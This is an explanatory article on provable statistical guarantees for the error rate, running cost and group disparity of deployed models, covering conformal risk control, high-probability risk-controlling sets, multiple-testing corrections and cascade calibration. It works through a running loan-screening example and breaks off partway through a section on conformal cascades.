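# Provable guarantees on the error, cost and group disparity of deployed machine learning systems

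## What does a guarantee about a deployed model promise?

A machine learning model is a function, fitted to past examples, that turns a new input into a prediction or a decision. Banks use such models to screen loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. An organisation that deploys a model, or uses it on real cases, may have to keep the model's behaviour within limits, such as an error rate below 5%, a fixed budget per case, or a small difference in how it treats men and women. Testing the model on a sample of cases gives an estimate of each quantity. A guarantee is a theorem that bounds the quantity's true value on cases nobody has seen yet, under stated assumptions about where those cases come from.

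Engineers usually follow a sequence that *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) calls "Pretrain, then Risk Control". They first train a model to perform well overall. Before deployment, they adjust a simple setting of the finished model, such as a cut-off, until they can prove a guarantee for the adjusted model. The proof uses only the model's outputs, so the same argument works for a scorecard with three variables and a neural network with billions of weights.

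### A model that screens loan applications

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans. The input X is an application, which lists the applicant's income, debts and years in their current job. The outcome Y is whether the applicant repays the loan if the bank grants it. The model gives each application a score, which estimates the chance of default. The bank approves applications with low scores, declines those with high scores and sends the rest to a loan officer. A single number λ sets the width of the middle range of scores.

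The loss is a number that grades one case. Here it is 1 if the model approves somebody who defaults or declines somebody who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. A case that goes to the officer counts as 0 because the model has made no decision. Losses can also reflect how serious an error is. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that reads MRI scans, where missing a stroke counts 100 and missing a normal result counts 0.1. The risk is the average loss over the whole distribution that generates the cases. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the bank can compute the average loss on a sample, called the empirical risk.

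That sample, the calibration data, consists of applications with known outcomes that played no part in training. Real lenders never learn whether a declined applicant would have repaid, so we assume that this bank once lent to 1,000 applicants picked at random, whatever their scores. We write P for the calibration distribution, which produced those 1,000 cases, and Q for the deployment distribution, which produces the applications that arrive once the model is running. The training data may come from a different distribution. Bates and colleagues point out that their theorem requires only that the calibration data and the later data share a distribution, so the bank could buy a model trained in another country and still obtain a valid guarantee from its own 1,000 cases.

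Guarantees usually connect the sample to future cases by assuming exchangeability, which means that every order of the data is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) formally defines a sequence as exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are files drawn at random from a drawer without replacement, even though those draws are not independent. If the 1,000 calibration files and the next application are exchangeable, the application is no more likely than any of the files to be the hardest of the 1,001.

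Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as an inequality between the joint distributions of X and Y in two domains. Suppose interest rates rise after the bank has collected its files. People with the same incomes and debts now default more often, and the guarantee the bank computed on the old files is no longer proven to hold.

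### Three limits as inequalities

The loss on one application is ℓ, and the cost of handling it is C. E stands for an average and Pr for a probability, and the subscript Q means that both are taken over the applications the deployed model receives.

- Error: E_Q[ℓ] ≤ α
- Running cost: E_Q[C] ≤ B, or alternatively Pr_Q(C > B) ≤ α
- Group disparity: |Pr_Q(approve | group 1) − Pr_Q(approve | group 2)| ≤ ε

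The two forms of the cost limit can lead to different systems. Suppose running the model costs $0.10 per application, an officer's review adds $30, and B is $5. A limit on the average lets the bank refer about 16% of applications, since 0.10 + 0.16 × 30 = 4.90. But every referred application costs more than $5, so the second form, with α at 5%, lets the bank refer at most 5%.

The bank could measure group disparity in several ways besides comparing approval rates. For example, it could compare false positive rates, which measure how often the model declines applicants who would have repaid. The limits also conflict with each other. The bank can reduce the model's error to zero by sending every application to the officer, but that costs $30.10 per application.

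### Average guarantees and high-probability guarantees

The inequalities above treat λ as fixed. In practice the bank chooses λ using its calibration data, so a different 1,000 files would have led to a different λ and a different risk. We write λ̂ for the chosen value and R(λ̂) for its true risk. There are two common ways to handle the randomness in R(λ̂).

An average guarantee has the form E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α, where the average is over random draws of both the calibration cases and the new case. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves such a guarantee for any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. A high-probability guarantee has the form Pr(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ. This probability is over the calibration data alone, because R already averages over new cases. Bates and colleagues prove guarantees of this form and suggest 10% as a representative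 value of δ.

Suppose 100 banks use the same model on the same population of applicants, each with its own calibration sample and a target error rate of 5%. Under the average guarantee, their true error rates should average 5% or less, though perhaps half the banks will be above 5%. Under the high-probability guarantee with δ at 10%, we should expect at least 90 banks to be at or below 5%. A bank can't learn from either guarantee whether its own error rate is above 5%.

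The spread between the banks shrinks as the number of calibration cases grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact spread for prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers given in place of a single one. The officer's band is an example, since a doubtful application receives the set {repay, default}. Suppose the bank aims at a 10% chance that the set misses the true answer, and no two scores tie. The true miss rate then varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 100 calibration cases and about 1 point for 1,000.

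Neither kind of guarantee implies the other at the same α. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, the high-probability guarantee allows a one-in-ten chance of a calibration sample that leads to a true error rate as high as 100%, so it alone limits the average risk only to 14.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%). An average guarantee of 5% alone allows a one-in-ten chance of a true error rate of 50%. Actual methods behave much better than these extremes, as the spread above suggests. The two guarantees also need different assumptions. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the high-probability guarantee for prediction sets needs independent draws, because a sample that is merely exchangeable need not come to resemble the true distribution as it grows.

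Both kinds of guarantee are older than machine learning. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks studied how large a sample one needs to set tolerance limits, which bound a range meant to contain a given share of a population. Classical statistics distinguishes regions that contain the required share on average from regions that contain it with probability 1 − δ, as Vovk (2012) explains in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The second form reappeared in the theory of learning that Leslie Valiant set out in 1984. Researchers came to call it PAC, for "probably approximately correct", where δ measures the "probably" and α the "approximately". Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in 1998, applied the average form to the predictions of arbitrary models, and Vovk later showed that its common split-sample version also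 has a PAC-type guarantee. The two papers on risk control then extended these guarantees from missed answers to more general losses, the high-probability form in 2021 and the average form in 2022.

Guarantees in this tradition are usually distribution-free, meaning that they hold for every distribution the data might have. The bank need not assume that incomes follow a bell curve or that defaults rise smoothly with debt. The guarantees are also finite-sample, which means that they hold at the actual sample size. An asymptotic guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit, and it can be badly wrong before then. If a model makes no mistakes on fifty calibration files, the standard asymptotic interval (the observed error rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error) has width zero, which implies that the model is perfect. But a model with a true error rate of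 5.8% would also make no mistakes on fifty files about one time in twenty, so the finite-sample upper limit at 95% confidence is 5.8%.

A guarantee of this sort can be valid and still useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that if the model fits the data poorly, the prediction sets become large, potentially infinite, while the coverage theorem still holds. For the bank, every output would be {repay, default}.

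### What a limit on the average leaves open

Suppose P and Q are the same and the true error rate of the bank's model is exactly 5%. The model then makes about 500 errors in 10,000 applications, and the limit doesn't restrict which applicants they affect. If 1,000 of the applicants are self-employed, the model could be wrong about 400 of them (40%) and only 100 of the other 9,000 (1.1%). Vovk gives a simpler example, in which a 5% error rate is made up of 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both could be unhappy with the 5% figure. A bank that wants a limit for the self-employed has to state and prove it separately.

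The 5% figure is even less informative about a single applicant, because it describes the whole stream of applications. She also belongs to groups such as the self-employed, people her age and people with her level of debt, and each group has its own error rate. For people with exactly her features, the model might be wrong 60% of the time or never. Methods that try to control risk closer to the individual level tend to provide less certainty. *ReCIRC* (2026), a refinement of conformal risk control, keeps a finite-sample guarantee on average risk no matter how poor its estimates of the risk for each kind of input are. It controls the risk at a given input only approximately, and that control depends on those estimates being accurate.

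The limit also doesn't hold for every single day. If the bank handles 100 independent applications a day, it should expect ten or more errors, at least twice the nominal rate, on about 2.8% of days, or about seven days in a working year of 250, even when every assumption holds.

### How formal verification differs

Formal verification offers non-probabilistic proofs about neural networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the task as showing that a network's output has some property for every input in a specified region, whereas a test checks one input at a time. In practice, the software searches for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

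*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a lender's network, which can be required to make the same decision on any two applications in the region that differ only in sensitive features, such as gender. No sample of applicants could establish this property, since it covers applications that nobody has submitted. For the same reason, the property still holds when the mix of applicants changes, so long as the new applications stay within the region. It does not imply the limit on group disparity, because a network that provably ignores gender can still approve men and women at very different rates if their incomes differ. Nor do equal approval rates show that a network ignores gender, since it may use gender to equalize them.

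Verification cannot establish that a model's predictions are true of the world. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network to classify animals. "This applicant will repay" is no easier to define. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues more broadly that strong proofs about the physical world would require complete symbolic rules and accurate data, neither of which is available. Statistical guarantees avoid the problem by taking the truth from labelled examples, so the bank can use the repayment outcomes of 1,000 people instead of a theory of creditworthiness.

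Large networks are also hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. Each task in the contest consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The property might cover one image and one permitted amount of distortion. One network in the contest has 138 million parameters, which is small compared with current language models. Even a completed proof may not apply exactly to the running system, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while computers run networks with rounded ones. The classification of an input very close to a decision boundary can therefore depend on details of the software.

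The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats statistical guarantees as the more feasible kind for complex systems, but notes that they can miss rare events and that they rest on assumptions about the inputs that may fail in practice. In the bank's case, a proof that the network ignores gender would still hold in a recession, but a 5% limit on its errors might not.

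## How can a limit on error be proved from a finite sample?

A recession would make the bank's calibration files misleading, but they can be misleading even in a stable economy, because a sample may contain unusually easy cases by chance. Suppose for now that P and Q are the same, so that a proof only has to allow for chance in the sampling. If P and Q differ in a known way, the bank can sometimes correct the proofs by weighting its files.

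### Counting the errors of a fixed model

Suppose the bank fixed every setting of a model, including λ, before it looked at the files. The model makes 20 errors on 500 independent cases, an observed error rate of 4%. We want an upper limit on the true error rate that will be too low in at most 5% of samples.

Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality gives a limit that is quick to calculate. The average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 falls short of the true average by x or more with probability at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for x gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n), which is about 0.055 for 500 cases. Adding the margin to the observed error rate gives an upper limit of about 9.5%.

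This limit is loose because the inequality has to cover losses that vary as much as a fair coin toss, while errors at a rate near 5% vary much less. When every loss is 0 or 1, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the bank can use that distribution instead of the inequality. For each candidate error rate, it computes the probability of 20 or fewer errors in 500 cases and rejects the rate if that probability is below 5%. The largest rate it does not reject is about 5.8%. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934, and Bates and colleagues recommend it whenever the loss is binary.

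Neither method proves a 5% limit from these 500 cases. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the bank would need about 1,350 cases to prove the limit by the exact method and about 15,000 by Hoeffding's inequality.

The exact method is simple when the model makes no errors in the sample. A model with error rate p gets through n independent cases without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. That limit is reassuring for common errors but can be too high for rare, severe failures. Suppose the bank fears that its model will approve a fraudulent loan of $1 million, and no such approval occurs in 1,000 files. The true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 300 such loans in 100,000 applications. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the bank would need about 300,000 cases without a failure,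 or about 474,000 if one failure turned up. Asking for 99% confidence instead of 95% only raises the limit from 3/n to 4.6/n, which takes about half again as many cases to offset, whereas a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

### Split conformal prediction

The limits above no longer apply if the bank uses the same files to choose λ. Split conformal prediction lets the bank choose λ from those files and still prove a limit on one kind of error, a prediction set that leaves out the true answer. The method needs a conformal score, a number that is large when an answer fits an input badly. The bank can build one from its model's estimated chance of default. If an applicant's estimated chance is 30%, the answer "repay" gets a score of 0.3 and "default" gets 0.7.

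The bank computes the conformal score of the true outcome in each of its n calibration files and sorts the results. Its threshold is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, or ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The prediction set for a new application contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the applicant above receives the set {repay}, and the bank approves the loan. An applicant with an estimated chance of 45% receives {repay, default}, because the two scores are 0.45 and 0.55, and the application goes to the officer. (A threshold below 0.5 would leave some applicants with an empty set, and the bank could refer them too.)

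For example, with 99 files and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 99 past cases and the new one are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the conformal score of the new applicant's true outcome is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the set contains the true outcome with probability 90%.

The argument would fail if the model had been trained on the 99 files. Models usually fit their training cases better than new ones, so the new score would tend to rank too high.

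For other sample sizes the coverage is k/(n + 1), which exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), as Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without the "+ 1" in the formula, a bank with 100 files would use the 90th smallest score and get coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, which is below the 90% target. With it, the bank uses the 91st and gets 90.1%. When the sample is very small, k is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every answer. To hold the miss rate to 1%, the bank needs at least 99 files to get an informative set.

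The 90% guarantee is an average over possible samples. For a particular sample of 99 independent files, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the scores as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is then the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers. If 100 banks each drew their own 99 files, we would expect about 46 of them to have coverage below 90%, and about six to have coverage below 85%. The middle 90% of banks would have coverage between roughly 85% and 94%. With 999 files each, that range would narrow to between 88.4% and 91.5%.

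### Conformal risk control

Many errors are a matter of degree. A model that outlines a tumour in a scan may find 80% of it, and a hospital may want to limit the average share that the model misses. Conformal risk control extends the rank argument to such losses. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on file i at setting λ, and B for the largest loss that can occur. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

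(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In effect, the bank adds an imaginary file with the worst possible loss and requires the average loss to be at most α. With 1,000 real files, a 5% limit and losses of 0 or 1, it can choose a setting that makes up to 49 errors. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

To prove the limit, suppose the bank also knew the outcome of the new application. It could then find λ*, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Shuffling the cases would not change λ*, so by exchangeability the expected loss on the new case at λ* equals the expected average over all n + 1, which is at most α. In practice the bank doesn't know the new loss, only that it cannot exceed B, so it uses B for the new loss when choosing λ̂. Any setting that keeps the average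 at or below α with B would also do so with the true loss, so λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ*. If the loss never rises with caution, the loss on the new case at λ̂ is no greater than at λ*, so its expected value is also at most α.

The theorem has two smaller conditions. The loss may jump as λ changes, but it must take the lower value at the jump. The most cautious setting must also keep the loss on every case at or below α, which the bank can achieve by sending everything to the officer.

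Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. They set a limit of 10% on the average share of a polyp that the model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. A result this close to 10% is expected, since they also prove that for independent cases and losses without predictable jumps, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 9.8% here.

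The proof requires B to be finite, and any other proof would need a similar restriction. If one application in a million leads to a loss of $100 million, these cases add $100 to the average loss per application, yet a sample of 1,000 files has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. Bates and colleagues show that if losses can be arbitrarily large and we assume nothing else about them, an upper limit valid for every distribution must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. The bank could cap the size of its loans. Otherwise it has to assume something about the distribution, such as a limit on the standard deviation relative to the mean, and the guarantee is then no longer distribution-free.

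### Guarantees that hold for most calibration samples

A bank that calibrates its model only once may prefer a high-probability guarantee. Risk-controlling prediction sets provide one if the files are independent draws.

For each λ, the bank computes an upper limit on the true risk, using any method that is valid with probability 1 − δ at a single setting. It then chooses the smallest λ such that the upper limit is below α there and at every more cautious setting. The bank examines many settings, and any of their limits could be wrong, but Bates and colleagues prove that the guarantee depends on the limit at only one of them. Let λ* now be the setting at which the true risk equals α. If the chosen setting has a true risk above α, it must be less cautious than λ*, since risk never rises with caution. The bank would have chosen it only if the upper limit at λ* was below α, which is the true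 risk there. The limit at λ* is wrong in this way with probability at most δ.

The table compares the rules for a bank with 1,000 files and a 5% limit on errors. For each rule, it gives the largest number of errors the model may make on those files at the chosen λ.

| Rule for choosing λ | Guarantee | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for chance | none | 50 |
| Conformal risk control | average | 49 |
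| Risk-controlling sets with the exact binomial limit | high-probability, δ = 10% | 40 |
| Risk-controlling sets with Hoeffding's limit | high-probability, δ = 10% | 16 |

The average guarantee requires the bank to allow one fewer error, while the high-probability guarantee requires it to allow ten fewer, which it does by referring more applications to the officer. Because the bank will deploy only one system, the high-probability guarantee seems worth the extra referrals, but only if the bank uses the exact limit.

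For losses that can take values other than 0 and 1, Bates and colleagues recommend a limit due to Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which works like a series of bets. For each candidate value of the risk, an imaginary gambler goes through the files one at a time and bets that the loss will be below that value. If the candidate is the true risk, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1/δ is at most δ. The bank can therefore rule out any candidate for which the gambler reaches that multiple. This limit is much tighter than Hoeffding's when losses vary little.

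Bates and colleagues also used simulations to estimate how many calibration cases are needed for the upper limit to come within 10% of the true risk. Around 1,000 cases are enough for a limit of 10%, a few thousand for 1%, and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

### When caution can make the loss worse

So far, widening the middle range could never add an error, because every application that goes to the officer counts as 0. But a wider range can increase other losses that a bank might care about, such as the error rate among the applications that the model decides by itself. Suppose the model decides 800 out of 1,000 applications and gets 40 wrong, which is 5%. If the bank widens the range and the officer takes over 100 applications that the model would have decided correctly, the rate rises to 40 out of 700, or 5.7%.

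Without monotonicity, conformal risk control can fail about as badly as the bound B allows. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an example in which many unsafe settings with independent losses are followed by one safe setting. The rule selects the first setting that does well enough on the calibration data, so an unsafe one may pass by luck. Suppose there are 99 files, the limit is 10%, and the true risk is 20% at every unsafe setting. Each unsafe setting then has about a 0.27% chance of passing. The expected loss is 4.7% with 100 unsafe settings, which is within the limit, but rises to 18.6% with 1,000, which exceeds it.

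Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the damage is limited when the bank chooses from a finite list of m settings. If the cases are independent and the most cautious setting has a true risk of at most α, the expected loss exceeds α by no more than

D = B√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

The bank can restore the original limit by aiming for α − D, provided the most cautious setting meets this stricter target. D depends much more on the sample size than on the number of settings, and doubling m from 100 to 200 barely changes it. For 100 settings and B = 1, D is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases, so a bank with a 5% limit could not use the method. With 10,000 cases D is 1.8 points, and the bank would have to aim for 3.2%. Reducing D to one point takes about 32,000 cases, whereas conformal risk control for a monotone loss needs only about 100 for a correction of that size. Aldirawi and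 colleagues also show that for some distributions the rule exceeds α by an amount of order √(log m / n), so a better proof could not remove this excess, although a different selection rule might.

An older remedy replaces each loss with its worst value at that setting or any more cautious one, which makes the loss monotone. The guarantee then holds in full, but the system may become very cautious. Aldirawi and colleagues compared the two remedies on a task of detecting objects in photographs, with 2,500 calibration images and a risk limit of 0.33. The system returned an average of 12.6 objects per image under the older remedy, 8.7 with the correction D and 5.1 with no correction. Both remedies kept the measured risk below the limit in about 98% or more of random splits. But the theorem doesn't seem to cover this experiment, because the most cautious setting had an estimated risk of about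 0.32, which is above the target of about 0.29 left after subtracting D.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead bases the guarantee on how much the chosen setting depends on any single case. Let β be the average amount by which the loss on a case rises when the bank chooses λ without that case instead of with it. If choosing λ on all n + 1 cases would keep the expected loss at or below α − β, then choosing it on the n calibration cases keeps the expected loss at or below α. The usual proof for monotone losses is the special case in which β is zero.

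For a model that may abstain, Angelopoulos shows that β is at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1). Cases are ranked by the model's confidence, and K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in that ranking when the bank removes one case. K tends to be small if the model's errors are concentrated among its least confident answers. A test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, aimed for 90% accuracy on the images the model classified. With 1,000 calibration images, β was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it with one. *Learn then Test* (2021), a high-probability method that can also choose among many settings on the same data, was much more conservative.

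These results are consistent with the lower bound of order √(log m / n), because that bound concerns the worst distributions, and a model that ranks its answers sensibly is far from that case. But the small correction is less well supported than D. Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data and leaves a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work, so the corrected procedure does not yet have a complete finite-sample guarantee. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) applies the approach to systems that switch between a given policy and an estimated fallback, where errors in the estimate can make the loss non-monotone.

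### A valid guarantee for a useless model

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that none of these proofs requires a good model. One can fairly object that a guarantee is worth very little if a useless model can meet it. For example, a procedure can reach 90% coverage without using the loan application, by returning {repay, default} nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise.

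The objection is correct about validity, but a bad model has to refer more applications to the officer to meet the same limit. Suppose the bank's model assigned its scores at random. It would be wrong on half of the applications it decided, so to keep errors below 5% of all applications, it could decide at most 10% of them and would refer the other 90%. At $0.10 for the model and $30 for a review, the average application would cost $27.10. A good model that met the same limit while referring 12% of applications would cost $3.70 per application. The error guarantee is the same for both models, so a bank that reported only the guarantee would hide the difference in cost.

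A poor model also produces larger prediction sets. Bates and colleagues consider the case where the model's estimated probabilities are exactly right and each answer carries a fixed penalty if it is correct but left out of the set. They prove that including the answers with the highest probability times penalty would then give sets at least as small on average as any others with the same or lower risk. Real estimates are never exactly right, so a better model can still produce smaller sets.

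A buyer should therefore ask for the referral rate or the average set size alongside the error limit. The referral rate is easier to measure than the error rate, because it depends only on the model's outputs. The bank can estimate it from recent applications without waiting years to learn who repaid.

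## Can error and running cost be held to limits together?

The bank wants its model to make errors on fewer than 5% of all applications, at an average cost below $5 per application. These limits conflict, so the bank has to search for a setting that meets both. It may have several models and several widths for the middle range to try. The more combinations it tries, the more likely it is that one appears to meet both limits only by chance.

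### How choosing the best setting breaks an error bar

Suppose the bank tries 25 settings, each with a true error rate just above 5%. With 1,000 files and δ at 10%, the exact binomial test passes a setting that makes at most 40 errors. Each setting has about an 8% chance of passing, which is acceptable if the bank tests only one. If the 25 settings made their errors independently, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one passed, and the bank would deploy it with a false guarantee. Settings of the same model tend to fail on the same applications, so the actual chance is lower.

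Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured the effect on a language model. Test-time scaling means using more computation on each answer, for example by sampling several solutions and returning the most common one. A recipe is a complete set of choices for test-time scaling, including the prompt, the number of samples and the rule for stopping. Li and Long ran 25 recipes with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each of 3,000 trials they drew 150 calibration problems, picked the recipe with the fewest errors and computed a standard 95% upper limit on its error rate. The error rate on the remaining problems was above that limit in 22.5% of trials, and in 8.7% when they picked from only four recipes. When they fixed the recipe before drawing the problems, the same formula failed in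 roughly 5% of trials, as expected for a 95% limit.

The bank could choose a setting on half of its files and test only that setting on the other half. This is valid, but it halves the data available for the test, and if the setting fails, the bank has no unused files for a second attempt.

### Testing every setting

*Learn then Test* uses all the files for both jobs. For each setting, the bank tests the null hypothesis that the true risk exceeds α. The p-value is small when a setting that broke the limit would be unlikely to do so well on the files. Because each setting has its own test, the method does not require the loss to fall as the system becomes more cautious, but the files must be independent draws.

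The bank then has to correct for running many tests. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. With 25 settings and δ at 10%, a setting needs a p-value of at most 0.4% to pass, which allows it 32 errors on 1,000 files instead of 40. The chance that any setting that exceeds the limit passes is then at most 25 × 0.4%, or 10%, so with probability at least 90% every setting that passes meets the limit. The bank may therefore choose among the passing settings for any reason, including their running cost on the same files.

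Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The bank puts the settings in order before it looks at the files, tests each one at the full 10% level and stops at the first failure. This is valid because the bank can approve a setting that breaks the limit only if the first such setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most 10%. A poor order doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but the bank may stop before it reaches a good setting.

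### An example with two limits

With two limits, the null hypothesis for a setting is that it exceeds at least one of them. The bank computes a p-value for each limit and uses the larger. If the setting exceeds the cost limit, for example, its cost p-value is at or below 10% with probability at most 10%, so the larger of the two p-values is also at or below 10% with probability at most 10%. The bank therefore doesn't need to divide δ between the limits.

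The average cost is $5 when the bank refers 16.3% of applications, so it can test both limits by counting. Suppose it tries four widths for the middle range on 1,000 files.

| Setting | Referred | Errors | p-value, error | p-value, cost | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (narrowest) | 110 | 46 | 0.31 | below 0.001 | 0.31 |
| B | 130 | 35 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| C | 145 | 31 | 0.002 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
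| D (widest) | 160 | 27 | below 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

All four settings are within both limits on the files, but A is too close to the error limit and D is too close to the cost limit. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.025, so only B passes. If the bank had decided beforehand to test in the order B, C, A, D, it would have approved B and C before stopping at A. It could then have chosen between B, which costs about $4.00 per application, and C, which costs $4.45 and makes fewer errors.

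With only an error limit, it is natural to test settings from the most cautious to the least. Here the bank would start with D, which fails the cost test, and would approve nothing. When limits conflict, the promising settings are somewhere in the middle of that order, and the bank may not know where.

### Finding a good order

In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) split the calibration data in two and use the first part to choose the order in which to test settings. They discard every setting that another setting beats on all the measures, which leaves the Pareto front. They order the remaining settings by each one's larger p-value, also computed on the first part, and then run fixed sequence testing on the second. If several settings pass, the user picks the one that does best on a measure that has no limit, such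 as speed.

The method helps most when there are many settings. Suppose the bank has three numbers to adjust with ten values each, which makes 1,000 settings. The Bonferroni correction would allow at most 25 errors on 1,000 files, an observed rate of 2.5%. If the bank instead uses 500 files to find the order, the first setting tested is allowed up to 18 errors on the other 500, or 3.6%. With only four settings, the Bonferroni correction on all 1,000 files also allows 3.6%, so splitting the data would not raise the allowed observed rate.

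Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues applied the method to language models that can save computation by skipping layers, dropping words from the input or leaving out some attention heads. These options interact, so it is hard to guess which combinations are safe. They report that, on several text classification tasks, their method kept several risks close to their limits and did better than the alternatives on the measures without a limit.

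### Setting several thresholds in sequence

Some systems apply their safeguards in a fixed order. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model whose answers pass through a series of filters. The first filter might block the answer if a score for unsafe content is too high, and the second might trigger a new answer if the first attempt is too similar to others. Each intervention has a cost, and each filter has a budget.

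Suppose each declined query costs the provider $1 in lost goodwill, and the budget for this is $0.05 per query. The first filter may then decline up to 5% of queries. A lower threshold declines more queries, so the provider picks the lowest one that stays within 5%. It then sets the second filter's threshold the same way, counting only the queries that got past the first. Because the provider sets one threshold at a time, it doesn't have to search a large grid of threshold combinations.

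Chance errors in the first threshold affect the second budget, because a looser first filter sends more queries to the second filter. Choosing thresholds that match each budget on the calibration data therefore gives no guarantee. Joshi and colleagues adapt the exchangeability argument behind conformal prediction to prove that the average cost of each filter stays within its budget. If the scores have no ties, the method leaves only an amount of order 1/n of each budget unused. It needs no correction for multiple tests, but its guarantee holds on average, whereas *Learn then Test* gives a high-probability guarantee. Pareto Testing would not help, because every combination of thresholds is on the Pareto front.

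In this example the limits apply to the cost of intervening. Within those limits, the method minimizes the share of answers that pass through unfiltered, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound on that share. Joshi and colleagues kept each risk close to its target in a test with two safety constraints and one uncertainty constraint, using a public dataset of safe and unsafe responses.

### Three kinds of guarantee for a cascade

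Many companies reduce the cost of language models with a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and passes harder queries to a more expensive one. Researchers have proved different guarantees about cascades, and a buyer could easily confuse them.

*C3PO* (Valkanas, Pal and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability that a single query goes over budget. Calibration doesn't require known correct answers, because a query's cost can be measured without them. This kind of limit suits a service that must respond within a fixed time, but it doesn't restrict how far over budget a query can go.

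*CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) limits the average cost instead. When a cheap model fails a coding task, the system can have it repair the code using the error message, have it start again with a new plan, or send the task to a stronger model. A trained router scores each option, subtracts λ times the option's cost, and chooses the option with the highest result. Raising λ never leads to a more expensive choice on the same task, so conformal risk control applies, with the budget in place of the error limit and the largest possible cost in place of the largest loss.

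He and colleagues calibrated the router on 360 failed tasks and tested it on another 360. Always calling the stronger model solved 68.6% of the tasks at an average of 0.72 cents each. At one budget, the router solved 71.7% for 0.26 cents, and with no cost penalty it solved 81.7% for 0.55 cents. The theorem covers only the cost. The percentages solved are measurements without a guarantee, because the share of tasks solved can rise or fall as λ changes.

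The cost guarantee may also not carry over directly to real use. Of the held-out tasks, 28% were fixable only by the cheap options, 45% only by the stronger model, and 27% by either. These shares add up to 100%, so the calibration data seem to include only tasks that at least one option could fix. In the full collection, about 30% of problems failed at first and could not be fixed by any option, while about 20% failed at first but were fixable. A deployed router would receive both kinds, and their costs may differ.

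In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) hold error to a limit but only try to reduce cost. Their cascade samples each model 16 times on a multiple-choice question and treats answers that appear often as a good fit. If 10 samples choose A, four choose B, and C and D get one each, a strict threshold might produce the prediction set {A} and a looser one {A, B}. The cascade accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise moves to the next model.

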